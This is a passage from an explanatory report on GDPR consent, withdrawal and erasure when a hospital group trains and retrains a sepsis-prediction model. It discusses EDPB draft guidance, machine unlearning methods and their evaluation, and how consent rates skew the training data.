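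The consent form must still define the area of research, and "scientific research" alone is too vague. A controller can define the area by field, such as oncology, or by the result it hopes for, such as better treatments from genetic research. The EDPB wants the definition to be clear enough for the controller to work out which data it needs and for people to understand what they are agreeing to. On that test, "research into emergency and intensive care" would probably be acceptable for the hospital group, but "health research using AI" probably would not, because it names a method but no field.

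Within its research area, broad consent can cover collecting, sorting and storing data, giving researchers access to them, and later projects, even those that take an unexpected direction.

Before each new project or stage, the controller has to check that the plan falls within the area of research people consented to and matches what they would reasonably expect. If patients consented to research into intensive care, a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will cost the most arguably falls within that area, but few patients would expect it to use their records. The EDPB advises controllers to consult groups that represent the people concerned, if possible. When a project falls outside the consent, the controller should ask for consent again.

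The controller should also publish detailed information about each project, for instance on a webpage, and let people subscribe to updates. Otherwise they cannot judge whether to withdraw. Beyond that, the EDPB suggests several safeguards for the controller to consider:

- an independent trustee who controls access to the data
- a time limit on the consent
- an oversight body that reviews proposed projects, which could include a participants' representative and the data protection officer
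- a technical tool for accepting or refusing individual projects, designed so that it does not leave out people who are less able to use it

An existing ethics board may be able to do the oversight body's work.

The EDPB illustrates this with a network of university hospitals that pools coded treatment data for research. Patients consent to a broad range of named medical disciplines, because the network wants to study people with several illnesses at once. If the network adds a discipline, it tells patients and asks whether they agree. An independent ethics committee must approve each project that uses patient data, and the network describes every project on a website and in a newsletter.

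In this network, a patient's consent allows new treatment data to be added to the database for five years. Researchers may keep using those data for a further period specified by the network, but data from later treatment can be added only if the patient consents again. For example, if a patient consents in March 2027 and returns with pneumonia in June 2032, hospital staff ask for her consent again at that visit. If she refuses, her pneumonia records are not added, but her records from 2027 to early 2032 remain available until the specified period ends or she withdraws.

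The sepsis group could use this design only for scientific research, because broad consent is limited to that purpose. Building the first version of the alarm could qualify if the group ran it as a genuine study, with a protocol, ethical review and published results. Retraining a finished product every quarter to keep it working is harder to describe as research, whether a hospital or a company does it. Routine retraining of a commercial product therefore needs consent to a specific purpose, such as keeping a named sepsis alarm accurate.

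A controller cannot rely on broad consent to research for product maintenance either. The EDPB presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose, but this presumption does not cover a change from research to another use. If the new use goes beyond the original consent, the controller must ask for consent again or establish another legal basis, and for health records it also needs an Article 9 exception. A group that foresees both uses should include two questions on the original consent form, one about research into intensive care and one about maintaining the alarm.

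### Dynamic consent, step by step

Dynamic consent means asking again as each new project or stage becomes known. Suppose that in 2028 the group wants to use its sepsis records to train a second model, which predicts kidney failure. It could proceed like this:

1. The group keeps the original consent for the sepsis alarm and a way to contact each patient.
2. Once it knows what the kidney model will predict and which data it needs, it writes a short description and a separate consent question.
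3. It sends both to the patients through the portal, and by post to those who do not use the portal.
4. It records each answer with the date and the wording. Silence counts as no for the kidney model and leaves the sepsis consent untouched.
5. It trains the kidney model only on the records of patients who agreed, and asks again if the plan changes in a way they did not accept.

The EDPB says dynamic consent is often the right choice when researchers stay in close contact with participants for a long time. It also recommends digital receipts that record what people agreed to, and a privacy dashboard where they can see how a controller uses their data and give or withdraw consent. A controller can combine broad and dynamic consent by asking for broad consent first and then asking separately about any project it doesn't cover.

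Long-running research programmes have put the idea into practice. The CHRIS study, a population health study in the Italian province of South Tyrol, recruited more than 13,000 adults between 2011 and 2018 and let them revise their choices online. Australian Genomics, a national research network, built a web platform called CTRL where participants can set and change their preferences about how researchers use their data. These programmes show that the technology is feasible. They are weaker evidence that the approach would work for the sepsis project, because their participants had volunteered for research, whereas the group's patients came to hospital for treatment and may ignore a message about a kidney model two years later.

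Asking for consent too often also does harm, because a patient who receives a request every quarter may start to click "yes" out of habit, which is hard to call informed consent. The group should therefore ask again only for real changes of purpose or data, and not for a routine retraining round that the original form already describes.

### Objections to the draft

The EDPB took comments on its draft until 25 June 2026, and several concern the work that broad consent creates. Four academics from Malta, Denmark and Germany with experience of brain imaging and research databases wrote *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026* (Sant, Bajada and colleagues, 2026). They accept that a controller should check each project against the consent, but object that the draft does not explain how to do or document this. They think a separate, extensive legal assessment for every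 student project would be disproportionate, so they ask whether the check can form part of an existing ethics application or data-management plan.

They also propose a short record that could list the area of research in the consent, how the project relates to it, what participants were told to expect, any material change in risks, recipients or methods, the safeguards, and the person or body that approved access. The sepsis group could fill in this one-page record before each quarterly round to help prove later that the training stayed within the consent.

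Sant and colleagues go further and warn against turning broad consent into dynamic consent, which they see as a burden on researchers and on participants who were willing to consent broadly. Their concern is reasonable for patients who prefer not to hear from researchers again. But the draft calls for asking again only when a project goes beyond the agreed research area or people's reasonable expectations, and in those cases the original consent doesn't help the researcher anyway. For projects within the agreed area, a webpage and an optional newsletter come close to what these critics want.

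Sant and colleagues' concern about cost is harder to dismiss. Someone has to maintain the project register, send the updates and coordinate participants' requests for as long as the research lasts. The organisation running a national database can employ people for that, but a regional hospital with two researchers may give up on the project. They want the final text to state that broad consent does not require an independent trustee or a new oversight body. The draft presents both as possible safeguards, so this would mostly be a clarification, but it would be useful if ethics committees would otherwise treat every suggestion as compulsory.

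Industry has a related complaint. CIPL's *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026) argues that broad consent was meant to be permissive, and that the recommended safeguards, added to the draft's six factors for recognising scientific research, make it complicated to use. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and the firm and more than 80 member companies help to fund it. It also asks the EDPB to confirm that iterative AI research, in which developers refine their hypotheses as they go, can count as scientific. If the EDPB agreed, more of the early work on a model could rely on broad consent, but maintaining a finished product would still be difficult to classify as research.

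CIPL also objects to the advice that controllers should keep contact details if they expect to use the data for further research. Deleting names and addresses is an ordinary way to protect people, and Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a controller to keep identifying data only to comply with the regulation. CIPL would prefer that controllers inform people through project websites, dashboards and public announcements.

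Those can work for notices but not for obtaining new explicit consent, because the controller has to reach a person to get an answer. A developer that deletes every contact detail can't ask again and must stay within the consent it already has. The sepsis group can largely avoid this dilemma because the hospital needs patients' addresses for their care and can send any questions itself, while the software company works with coded records.

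The EDPB had not published the final version of its research guidelines by early December 2026. Its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interest, went out for consultation in October 2024 and became final in November 2026. At the same pace, the research guidelines would be final in the spring of 2028. Until then, the draft is good evidence of how data protection authorities read the law, but its details may change.

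The proposed Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, which would affect who can use broad consent. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November 2026, supports the idea ahead of negotiations between the EU's lawmakers. It calls for a definition based on the nature and methods of the research rather than its expected contribution to innovation. That wording would protect exploratory and replication studies but would do little for a company that retrains a product to keep its customers.

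### Which changes the sepsis consent covers

The consent item for the sepsis alarm names a specific purpose, so it does not depend on the rules for broad consent. Some changes fall within that consent, some fall within it but require a notice to patients, and the rest need new consent. The EDPB's draft lists changes that researchers must announce. The underlying duty to keep people properly informed also applies outside research.

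Notifying patients of a new use cannot extend their consent to it, because a patient who overlooks the notice stays in the dataset. That is acceptable only if the patient had already agreed to the use. The following table applies this to the sepsis form. The sorting is an interpretation, since neither the GDPR nor the EDPB sets rules specifically for retraining.

| Change | What the group needs | Reason |
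|---|---|---|
| New blood results from patients who signed | Covered | The purpose and the kinds of data are the same, and the form mentions quarterly retraining. |
| Records of patients who never signed | New consent | One patient's consent does not cover another patient's record. |
| A new blood marker as a feature | Covered | The form lists blood results, and the marker is one more of them. |
| Chest X-rays or genetic results as features | New consent | The form lists the kinds of data, and these are not among them. |
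| A neural network in place of logistic regression | Notice | The purpose is the same, but a new method can change the risks, for instance if the model retains more detail about individuals. |
| A different software company as processor | Notice | The form names Example Software, so the information in it would be out of date. |
| Training after 31 December 2031 | New consent | The patients agreed to a use with an end date. |
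| Predicting kidney failure as well as sepsis | New consent | This is a new purpose. |
| Retraining a version for sale to other hospitals | New consent | The form describes a warning system for staff and does not mention a product for sale. |
| New shareholders in the hospital group | Covered | The same organisation remains the controller and uses the data for the same purpose. |
| A merger that creates a new hospital company | Notice, at least | The controller's identity changes, even if the project does not. |
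| Sale of the training records to another company | New consent | The buyer would be a controller that the form does not name. |

Fresh data are the easiest case, but the form could cover them more clearly. Most readers would take its promise to use "your data each time" until 2031 to include records from later hospital visits, but some might think it means only the record as it stood when they signed. Adding "This includes records from future visits" would remove the ambiguity.

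The group's lawyers might dispute the row about sales to other hospitals, because the form describes a program that "warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis", which could apply to any hospital. But a patient reading the form on admission would think of the hospital they were in, and the group has to prove that patients agreed to more than that. The answer may differ if the group only licenses a finished version to another hospital and never trains on the records for that hospital's benefit, since licensing involves no new training. The group must still establish whether the model itself contains personal data before handing it over.

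The original wording of the consent form matters if the project is extended beyond 2031. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research sponsor tells participants that it will store their health data for seven years after the project and may extend the period if it finds more funding. Once it gets the funding, it notifies them and keeps the data for another seven years. The sepsis form mentions no possible extension and promises to delete the training copy, so keeping that copy would break the promise even if participants were notified.

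When a notice is enough, the group must send it early enough for patients to react. According to the EDPB, how early depends on factors such as how intrusive the use is, how sensitive the data are and whether the people concerned are vulnerable. Sant and colleagues ask the EDPB to confirm that no universal waiting period applies. For the sepsis alarm, a notice one full quarter before the affected round would give patients time to withdraw and cause the group little trouble, because the old version can keep running until then.

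### When the data get a new owner

The sale of 23andMe raised the question of what happens to consent when a whole genetic database changes owners. The American company had sold saliva tests to about 15 million people, most of whom had agreed to let it use their data for research. In March 2025 it filed for bankruptcy protection and looked for a buyer. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, outbid it later that year with $305 million.

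More than two dozen US states went to court, arguing that 23andMe could not sell people's genetic data without their express consent. The company's privacy policy had told customers that it might transfer their data in a bankruptcy or sale. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale to TTAM in June 2025, and it closed in July. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data or leave the research programme. The research consents therefore passed to the new owner along with the data, and customers who had given them stayed in the programme unless they acted to leave.

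A European controller could not safely copy this approach. A clause about unnamed future buyers tells people that a sale may happen, but the EDPB expects consent to identify the controllers that rely on it, and nobody can name a buyer years in advance. If the buyer acquires only the database, it is safer to ask each person for consent again and exclude anyone who does not reply from training. If it buys the company that holds the data, the controller remains the same legal entity, so the existing consent can continue for its original purpose.

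That distinction is rather artificial to customers, since either deal can give the same unfamiliar company control of their genetic data. A takeover also tends to bring new plans, and a drug company that acquires a testing service will probably want to do more with the data than the service did. Each new plan then needs to be compared with the original consent form.

The hospital group can prepare for a sale while drafting its consent form. The form could promise that the group will tell patients before any merger or takeover, and that no buyer will use their training records until they have agreed. If a sale goes ahead, the group should suspend the quarterly retraining on the day of the transfer. If the buyer can lawfully use the model, it can keep running the existing version while it waits for patients' answers, then resume training with the records of those who agreed.

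## Acting on withdrawal of consent

A patient who agreed to the sepsis training can withdraw her consent at any time before the training ends in 2031, even if the project hasn't changed. By the time she withdraws, her data may have gone into a stored training copy, the records engineers are preparing for the next round, and the alarm already running on the wards. The GDPR has clear rules for the stored copy and the next round. It is unsettled whether the GDPR also requires the group to change the alarm, and the practical answer depends on what engineers can do to a trained model.

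### Stopping, erasing and keeping

Under Article 7(3), withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a patient consents in December 2026 and withdraws in February 2028, the training done in between remains lawful, provided her consent was valid. After she withdraws, the controller has no consent for further use of her data. The EDPB expects the controller to stop the operations that relied on consent and to delete or anonymise the data, unless another lawful basis justifies keeping them. The controller should then confirm the erasure to the person.

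Once she withdraws consent, engineers may no longer label her record or use it to train or validate the model or check its accuracy. Storage is also processing, so the group cannot keep the training copy on a server, even if nobody uses it.

Article 17(1)(b) gives a person who withdraws consent the right to have their data erased without undue delay. The EDPB describes this as erasure at the person's request, but also concludes that the controller must erase the data after a withdrawal unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Few patients would know to send two requests, so the group should treat one click on the portal as both a withdrawal of consent and a request for erasure. Under Article 12(3), the group normally has at most a month to tell the patient what it has done.

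The group has to delete the main training copy, the label files doctors produced, any feature tables engineers derived from the record, and the copies on the software company's servers. Article 19 also requires it to tell any other recipients of the data about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The hospital group keeps the patient's ordinary chart for her care. Anything else it wants to keep needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception that fit the reason for keeping it. If a law requires hospitals to preserve charts for a fixed number of years, for example, that law lets the group store the chart but does not let engineers copy it back into the training set.

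### The research exception to erasure

Article 17(3)(d) lets a controller refuse erasure if it needs the data for scientific research and erasing them would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The controller must also have the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires for research. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly. A controller must show that the data are strictly necessary and consider the circumstances of each request, so it cannot have a policy of refusing all requests.

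The EDPB points out that erasing the data of those who ask may not seriously harm a project that uses data from many people. The controller is more likely to be justified in refusing to erase data if the project has few participants and each one is important for the result.

This distinction has a statistical basis, because the uncertainty of an average is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. Losing one person increases the uncertainty by about 1.7% in a study of 30 and by about 0.0003% in a dataset of 160,000. A participant in a small study may also be the only one who had a particular complication, whereas the sepsis dataset probably contains many similar cases. Even a large dataset can include a small group that matters, such as a dozen transplant patients, but the controller would have to show that its research is about them.

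The EDPB also accepts that erasure may seriously impair research into long-term trends if the request arrives while the research is still in progress. In its example, an institute studies the history of an open-source software project. A developer who has changed his first name asks the institute to delete an entry that shows the old one. The institute may refuse, because deleting the entry would falsify the history of who worked on the software at each point in time. By contrast, a sepsis model can be trained without any one patient's data.

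The research exception is therefore of little use for the alarm, whose routine retraining hardly counts as research anyway. It also lifts only the duty to erase, so if the group kept a record after consent was withdrawn, it would still need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for storing it. The research exception mainly helps researchers who relied on something other than consent from the start. The EDPB wants controllers who expect to use it to tell people so in advance. It asked for comments on erasure when it published the draft, according to MLex's *Input sought on EU guidelines for science data processing* (2026), so the final version may define the threshold more precisely.

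### Whether the trained model has to change

Suppose that engineers trained the current alarm in January 2028 and the patient withdraws in February. The group deletes her training copy and leaves her out of the April round. Until then, the alarm on the wards still reflects her data to some tiny degree. Whether Article 17 reaches the parameters of a trained model is "legally untested", as Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, put it. (An authority's power to order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model is a separate matter, because this training was lawful.)

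The argument for a duty is that Article 17 covers personal data in any form. Models can retain information about individual training records, and attackers can sometimes extract it. If the alarm contains personal data about the patient, then storing and running it are further processing, which her consent no longer covers. Porter and colleagues note that regulators have not ruled this out. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models calls for a case-by-case assessment, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepts that people's rights may apply to data contained in a model. Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, go further and argue that erasure must extend to models built on the data. Otherwise, a controller could train a model quickly and keep benefiting from the data of people who withdrew consent.

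The argument against a duty to change the trained model is that Article 17 requires the erasure of personal data but does not mention the data's influence on a model. A logistic regression trained on 160,000 patients may consist of fifty weights, each shaped by all of those patients, so no part of it can be tied to one person. Article 7(3) protects training that took place before the withdrawal, and that protection would mean little if the controller then had to undo the result. A less accurate new version could also harm other patients. Finally, EU lawmakers chose a forward-looking rule in the European Health Data Space, a law on sharing health records. Porter and colleagues report that it lets people opt out of future secondary use but does not require the removal of their data from existing models.

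That last comparison is weak because someone who opts out objects to a use that the law permits without consent, whereas a patient who withdraws consent removes the legal basis the controller relied on. The rest of the argument is sound for models that hold no personal data. On the most convincing reading, the duty depends on whether the particular model contains personal data, which the group has to test. If it does, the group must erase those data as it would from a spreadsheet. If it does not, Article 17 requires no change, although the group must still keep any promise on its consent form. On the sepsis form, the group promises only to leave the data out of later versions.

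### Training again without the record

The surest way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that record. Porter and colleagues use full retraining as the standard for judging every other method, but warn that it can take days or weeks for large models. They recommend it as the default for small ones. A logistic regression on 160,000 rows usually trains in minutes at most on an ordinary computer, and checking that the new version is accurate and safe takes longer than training it.

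Engineers also have to repeat the preparation. They usually scale each feature by its average and fill gaps with typical values, calculating both from the training records. They may also use the validation records to set the alarm threshold. If they reuse those numbers or start from the old weights, the withdrawn record can still slightly affect the new version.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method for large models that takes less computation than retraining the whole model, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Engineers divide the training data into shards and put each person's data in only one of them. They train a separate model on each shard and combine the models' predictions, for example by averaging them. Within each shard, they add the data in slices and save the model after each slice. When someone withdraws consent, the engineers go back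 to the version saved before that person's slice was added and retrain only that shard's model from there, without the person's data.

The saving depends on how many shards the withdrawals affect. With S shards of equal size, the chance that one random withdrawal misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/S. The chance that k independent withdrawals all miss it is (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

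S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

If the group divided its 160,000 training records into 20 shards of 8,000, the result would be:

| Withdrawals handled together | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

A hundred withdrawals would affect nearly every shard, even though they amount to only one patient in 1,600. Using more shards would reduce the share that needs retraining but make the model worse. With 1,000 shards, 100 withdrawals would affect about 95 of them, but each shard's model would learn from only 160 patients, or about five sepsis cases if 3% of patients had sepsis. *GRIN+* (Huang and Wang, 2026) also criticises SISA for needing a lot of storage and computation and for disrupting normal training.

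For the sepsis alarm, sharding would save almost no computing. The group adds new patients every three months, and they would be spread across all the shards, so it would have to retrain every shard even if nobody withdrew. Sharding is useful when a controller must act on each withdrawal immediately and a full training run takes a lot of computing. Handling 100 withdrawals one by one would then take 100 shard retrainings, which use about as much computing as five full runs. Without sharding, it would take 100 full runs.

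The three-month cycle therefore removes withdrawn records from the alarm without any special technique, but it can be slow. A patient who withdraws the day after a new version goes live waits about 90 days for the next one, and the average wait is about 45 days if withdrawals arrive evenly. If tests show that the alarm contains personal data, it would be hard to call 90 days "without undue delay". The group should then run an extra round of training, which for a model this small takes little work beyond checking the new version.

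### Changing the model without retraining it

Approximate machine unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of training a new one. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step for the withdrawn records, changing the weights to increase the model's errors on them. Other methods estimate which weights the records affected most and change only those, or train the model to answer differently on the withdrawn records while preserving its answers on the rest. These methods aim to produce a model close to the one that full retraining would have produced, so researchers compare the two.

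The study by Chen, Thakur and colleagues is the closest to the sepsis project. It used blood tests and vital signs from emergency departments in four English NHS trusts. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict COVID-19, using about 86,000 records from Oxford. They then removed 1%, 5% or 10% of these records at random and tried six unlearning methods, including a new one of their own. They measured accuracy by the chance that the model ranks an infected patient above an uninfected one. After a 10% removal, a fully retrained model scored 0.875 on later Oxford patients, while the six methods scored between 0.80 and 0.86.

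The researchers checked the removal with membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means that the attacker is guessing. After a 1% removal, the retrained model scored 0.52, but the six shortcut methods scored between 0.73 and 0.80, so the removed records were still easy to detect. After a 10% removal, all six methods scored close to 0.5, but the models had also lost accuracy. The 1% result is discouraging for withdrawals, because a controller will usually have to remove a small number of records.

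Unlearning also affected patients who had not withdrawn. When Chen, Thakur and colleagues removed 5% of the records, the five existing methods increased disparities between ethnic groups by 1% to 109% on the NHS data, depending on the method and measure. Their own method, designed to prevent this, reduced the disparities in most tests. A hospital that uses unlearning when a patient withdraws consent therefore has to check that the alarm still works equally well for different groups of patients.

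Some methods for removing records from a trained model can ruin it. In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 30,000 hospital records from a US intensive-care database to predict ten common diagnoses. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how completely and correctly it identified the diagnoses. When they removed 128 records in one test, full retraining without them gave a score of 0.58, but plain gradient ascent gave 0.06, which would make the model useless.

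Another method, SCRUB, which the researchers rated best overall at balancing accuracy with privacy, had an apparently good score of 0.62. On the removed records themselves, however, it scored 0.65, almost the same as the original model's 0.64, while the retrained model scored 0.60. The membership test did not establish whether SCRUB had removed anything. Sharma and colleagues converted the test's result to a scale on which 0 means that the attacker cannot tell removed records from unseen ones, and the original model scored 0.04 before they had removed any records. A score near 0 on this test is therefore very weak evidence of removal.

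Results for medical images are also mixed. Huang and Wang removed 10% of the training images from three datasets and compared their method with full retraining. Their method was 7 to 17 times faster, and on brain scans and skin images it was slightly more accurate than the retrained model. On a set of 780 breast ultrasound images, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 83% after retraining. The membership scores were close to 50% on all three sets, but ordinary fine-tuning, which includes no step designed to remove anything, also scored close to 50% on the brain scans.

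For records in tables, removing data from a model without fully retraining it can save very little time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE*, tested a removal method on tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are common in health prediction. They removed up to 40% of the records from sets of 81,412 diabetes records and 48,842 census records. The models kept about 95% of their accuracy, but the method was only 21 to 50 seconds faster than full retraining. To check removal, they altered 5% of the training records to plant a false pattern, removed those records and tested whether accuracy recovered to roughly that of a model trained on clean data. This shows that the method can remove a strong artificial pattern, but not that it removes the faint effect of one ordinary patient's record.

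Methods that avoid full retraining can save more time with neural networks. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) reports that three existing methods were between 3 and 46 times faster than retraining for removing 5% of a table of purchase records. The paper leaves another method out of the comparison because it was slower than retraining.

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that most of the theory covers models with few parameters and training problems with a single lowest point of error. Logistic regression fits that description, so the best guarantees apply to the kind of model a hospital can most easily retrain. The accuracy and certifiability of most methods "remain poorly understood", according to the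 review.

Porter and colleagues conclude that approximate methods may be inadequate when a patient withdraws consent, and that the controller may then need to use a certified method, fully retrain the model or retire it. The experiments support that caution. The sepsis group has no reason to rely on an approximate method, because it can easily retrain its model from scratch. A developer with a very large model has a harder choice, and should decide how it will handle withdrawals before it asks for consent.

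### A routine for the sepsis alarm

Controllers often have trouble with much simpler deletions. In February 2026, the EDPB adopted a report on how 764 controllers across Europe handle erasure requests. It found recurring weaknesses in practice, according to the blog post Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026). The hospital group can avoid most of them by deciding in advance who does what:

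1. Block the record at once. The portal logs the time of the withdrawal and marks the consent as withdrawn, which stops any further labelling, testing or training with the record.
2. Set a cut-off date for each version. Engineers might fix the list of training records on 31 March and train the model on 1 April. Before the new version goes live, they compare the list with the latest withdrawals. If anyone has withdrawn since the cut-off, they repeat the run without that person's record.
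3. Delete every training copy. The group sets a short deadline, such as seven days, for itself and the software company, and the company confirms its deletion in writing. Backups that nobody can edit expire on a fixed schedule.
4. Keep an exclusion list. Alongside the consent check before each run, a list of the codes of people who have withdrawn gives a second check in case someone restores an old backup.
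5. Train from fresh weights, and recalculate the averages, fill-in values and alarm threshold.
6. Limit the use of old versions. A hospital may need to return to the previous version if the new one fails, but that version may include people who have since withdrawn. Engineers should retrain it without their records where possible and delete versions that the group no longer needs.

The exclusion list is also personal data. Article 17(3) lets a controller keep data needed to comply with a legal obligation or to defend legal claims. If the list reveals health information, Article 9(2)(f), the exception for legal claims, is probably the best ground for keeping it. The list should contain only a code and a date, and the group should use it only for exclusion.

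As proof of removal, the group can keep the list of record codes for each run, the version of the training script, and a log showing that none of the codes belonged to anyone who had withdrawn by the cut-off. It should store these lists separately and delete them when it no longer needs the proof. Porter and colleagues recommend a register that links each model version to its data, and logs that nobody can alter. These records are better evidence than a membership test, which can fail to detect traces of withdrawn data in the model. They are even more important if an outside company trains the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that the honesty of companies offering it is often questionable. The group should therefore have a contractual right to inspect the company's training logs rather than rely only on its written assurance.

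The patient needs a much shorter explanation:

> On 12 February 2028, you withdrew your consent to the use of your data to train the sepsis alarm, and we stopped using your data for training that day. We deleted our training copy on 16 February, and Example Software has confirmed that it deleted its copy. We trained the current version of the alarm in January, before you withdrew, so it still reflects your data. We plan to replace it on 3 April with a version trained without your data, and we will write to you if that date changes. We will keep your ordinary medical record for your care, and staff will still use the alarm for you. We will also keep a short note of your consent and withdrawal so that we can prove we followed your decision. If you are unhappy with how we handled this, you can complain to the data protection authority.

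The group should check each statement in this message before sending it. If the April version fails its safety checks and the old one stays in use, the group should tell the patient about the delay and the new date.

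## How asking for consent changes the training data

Withdrawals remove records from the training set a few at a time, but many more are missing from the start because some patients refuse consent and others never answer the request. The hospital group promised to use its sepsis alarm for all patients, including those who did not agree to the use of their records for training. The alarm may work less well for patients whose records were never in the training data if they differ from those who consented.

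### How many people say yes

An opt-in procedure lets researchers use a record only if the patient agrees, while an opt-out procedure lets them use it unless the patient objects. Only an opt-in can count as consent under the GDPR, but an opt-out can serve as a safeguard when a law permits using records without consent.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of the reuse of routine health records. In the 13 studies that used only an opt-in, 84% of about 72,000 people consented, with rates from 18.6% to 99%. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% stayed in.

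The 84% average is a poor guide for planning, because three large studies supplied more than four-fifths of the people. In the largest, interviewers asked parents for consent at the end of a phone call about vaccinations. The median of the 13 studies is 66%. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) had found a similar rate, with 66.9% of 161,604 patients consenting across 17 studies.

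Of 44,819 former inpatients whom Geneva's university hospital asked by post for a general consent to research, only 23% signed (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, *REPRESENT*, 2023).

Only one study in the review by de Man and colleagues directly compared opt-in with opt-out consent. Australian researchers randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one of the two procedures for linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. In the opt-in group, 21% of mothers participated, compared with 95.6% in the opt-out group. Since only 4.4% of the opt-out group objected, the default seems to have determined participation for about three-quarters of the mothers. The pattern was similar in Geneva, where 6% of patients refused and 64% did not reply.

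The way researchers ask also seems to matter. In the opt-in studies, 90% of people consented when the request was part of registration or intake, 86% when someone asked them aloud, and 57% when the request came by post. Among the postal studies, the counts in the review's table give 61% where researchers sent reminders and 53% where they did not. The review's text gives 75.5% with reminders, which does not match those counts. More people agreed to broad consent (90%) than to consent for a single study (79%). These comparisons are between different studies in different countries, so some of the gaps may reflect differences between the patients rather than how they were asked.

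### Who is missing

In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, people who consented differed most consistently in education. Both studies that measured it found that they were better educated. One of two studies found that they had higher incomes, and one of two found that they lived in less deprived areas. De Man and colleagues also conclude that people who consented were more likely to be men, but only one of four studies found this. Between them, the two opt-out studies found no significant differences in education, income or health, but only one study compared each of these.

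People who consent may be healthier or sicker than those who don't. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, the cancer had spread in 3% of patients who had consented and 13% of those who had not, though staff may never have asked some of the second group. In Geneva, the people who consented were sicker. Of these, 7.6% had cancer, compared with 4.2% of those who did not reply. Kho and colleagues found differences in health in all six studies that examined it, but not in a consistent direction.

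Bosmani and colleagues found that 64% of the people who signed the consent form were Swiss, compared with 48% of those who did not reply. Younger people, people who did not speak French, and patients with dementia or drug problems were less likely to sign. The hospital had the form in 11 languages but first sent it in French, so some patients may not have understood it.

Asking for genetic data can change who agrees. In the Takashima study in Japan, which Kho and colleagues included in their review, women were as likely as men to agree to the use of their medical records together with surveys and a blood sample. When researchers added genetic testing to the request, women became less likely to agree.

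### Attitudes to AI and to companies

Understanding Patient Data (2026), a British programme that studies public views on health data, reports that in a May 2026 poll of 1,279 people in the UK, 89% were comfortable with the use of their health data, but 49% said that it depends on the situation. Its *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* adds that 35% supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools, compared with 45% for research.

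Support also depends on which organisation works with the health service. It was 46% for universities, 42% for drug companies and 35% for technology companies. A consent form that names a technology company may therefore get fewer signatures than one that names a university.

Poll answers are a weak guide to what people do. England lets patients opt out of the use of their confidential records for research and planning, and 5.62% had done so by 31 May 2026. But in the poll, which covered the whole UK, 27% thought they had opted out.

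Opt-out rates can also differ widely between areas when the national rate is low. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, examined June 2021, when a plan to collect family doctors' records in a central database caused a rush of objections. The national opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% within a month. At the end of that month, the rate was 2.3% in Doncaster and 11.4% in Oldham. The researchers found no clear link between an area's opt-out rate and how deprived it was.

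### A worked example

Suppose a tenth of the hospital group's 200,000 patients belong to a minority in which 8% develop sepsis, compared with 4% of everyone else. Overall, 70% of patients consent, but only half of the minority do. Among both the minority and everyone else, patients with sepsis are as likely to consent as those without it.

| | All patients | Patients who consent |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 200,000 | 140,000 |
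| Minority records | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Minority share of records | 10% | 7.1% |
| Sepsis cases in the minority | 1,600 | 800 |
| Sepsis cases among everyone else | 7,200 | 5,200 |
| Overall sepsis rate | 4.4% | 4.3% |

An engineer who compared only the overall rates would probably miss the loss of half the minority's cases. The model may still perform adequately, since a logistic regression with fifty weights can learn a good deal from 800 cases, especially if the same signs precede sepsis in all patients. The lost cases matter more for a larger model, or for one that needs to learn a different pattern for the minority.

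Validation suffers more clearly. If engineers hold back a fifth of the records, they have 160 minority cases on which to test the alarm, instead of 320. The 95% margin of error for the share p of n cases that the alarm catches is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an alarm that catches 80% of cases, this margin grows from 4.4 to 6.2 percentage points. If the alarm actually catches 74% of cases in the minority and 80% among everyone else, a test on all the records would probably reveal the 6-point gap, because the margin for the difference is about 5 points. With only the consenting patients' records, that margin is about 7 points, and the engineers could easily attribute the gap to chance.

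### Evidence on accuracy and fairness

Researchers have rarely followed real consent decisions through to a model's accuracy or fairness. The closest work covers parts of the problem.

Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% a rare cancer, with no link between the two. When both conditions affected whether people opted out, a false link could appear in the remaining data. When only one condition affected opting out, the estimate was less precise but still correct. A predictive model could learn the same false link, although the researchers did not train one.

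*I Prefer not to Say* (2022) found, on artificial data, that a standard model could penalise people who left an optional question blank, giving them a worse prediction than the information they had provided would justify. However, a patient who refuses consent to training withholds a whole record rather than one answer.

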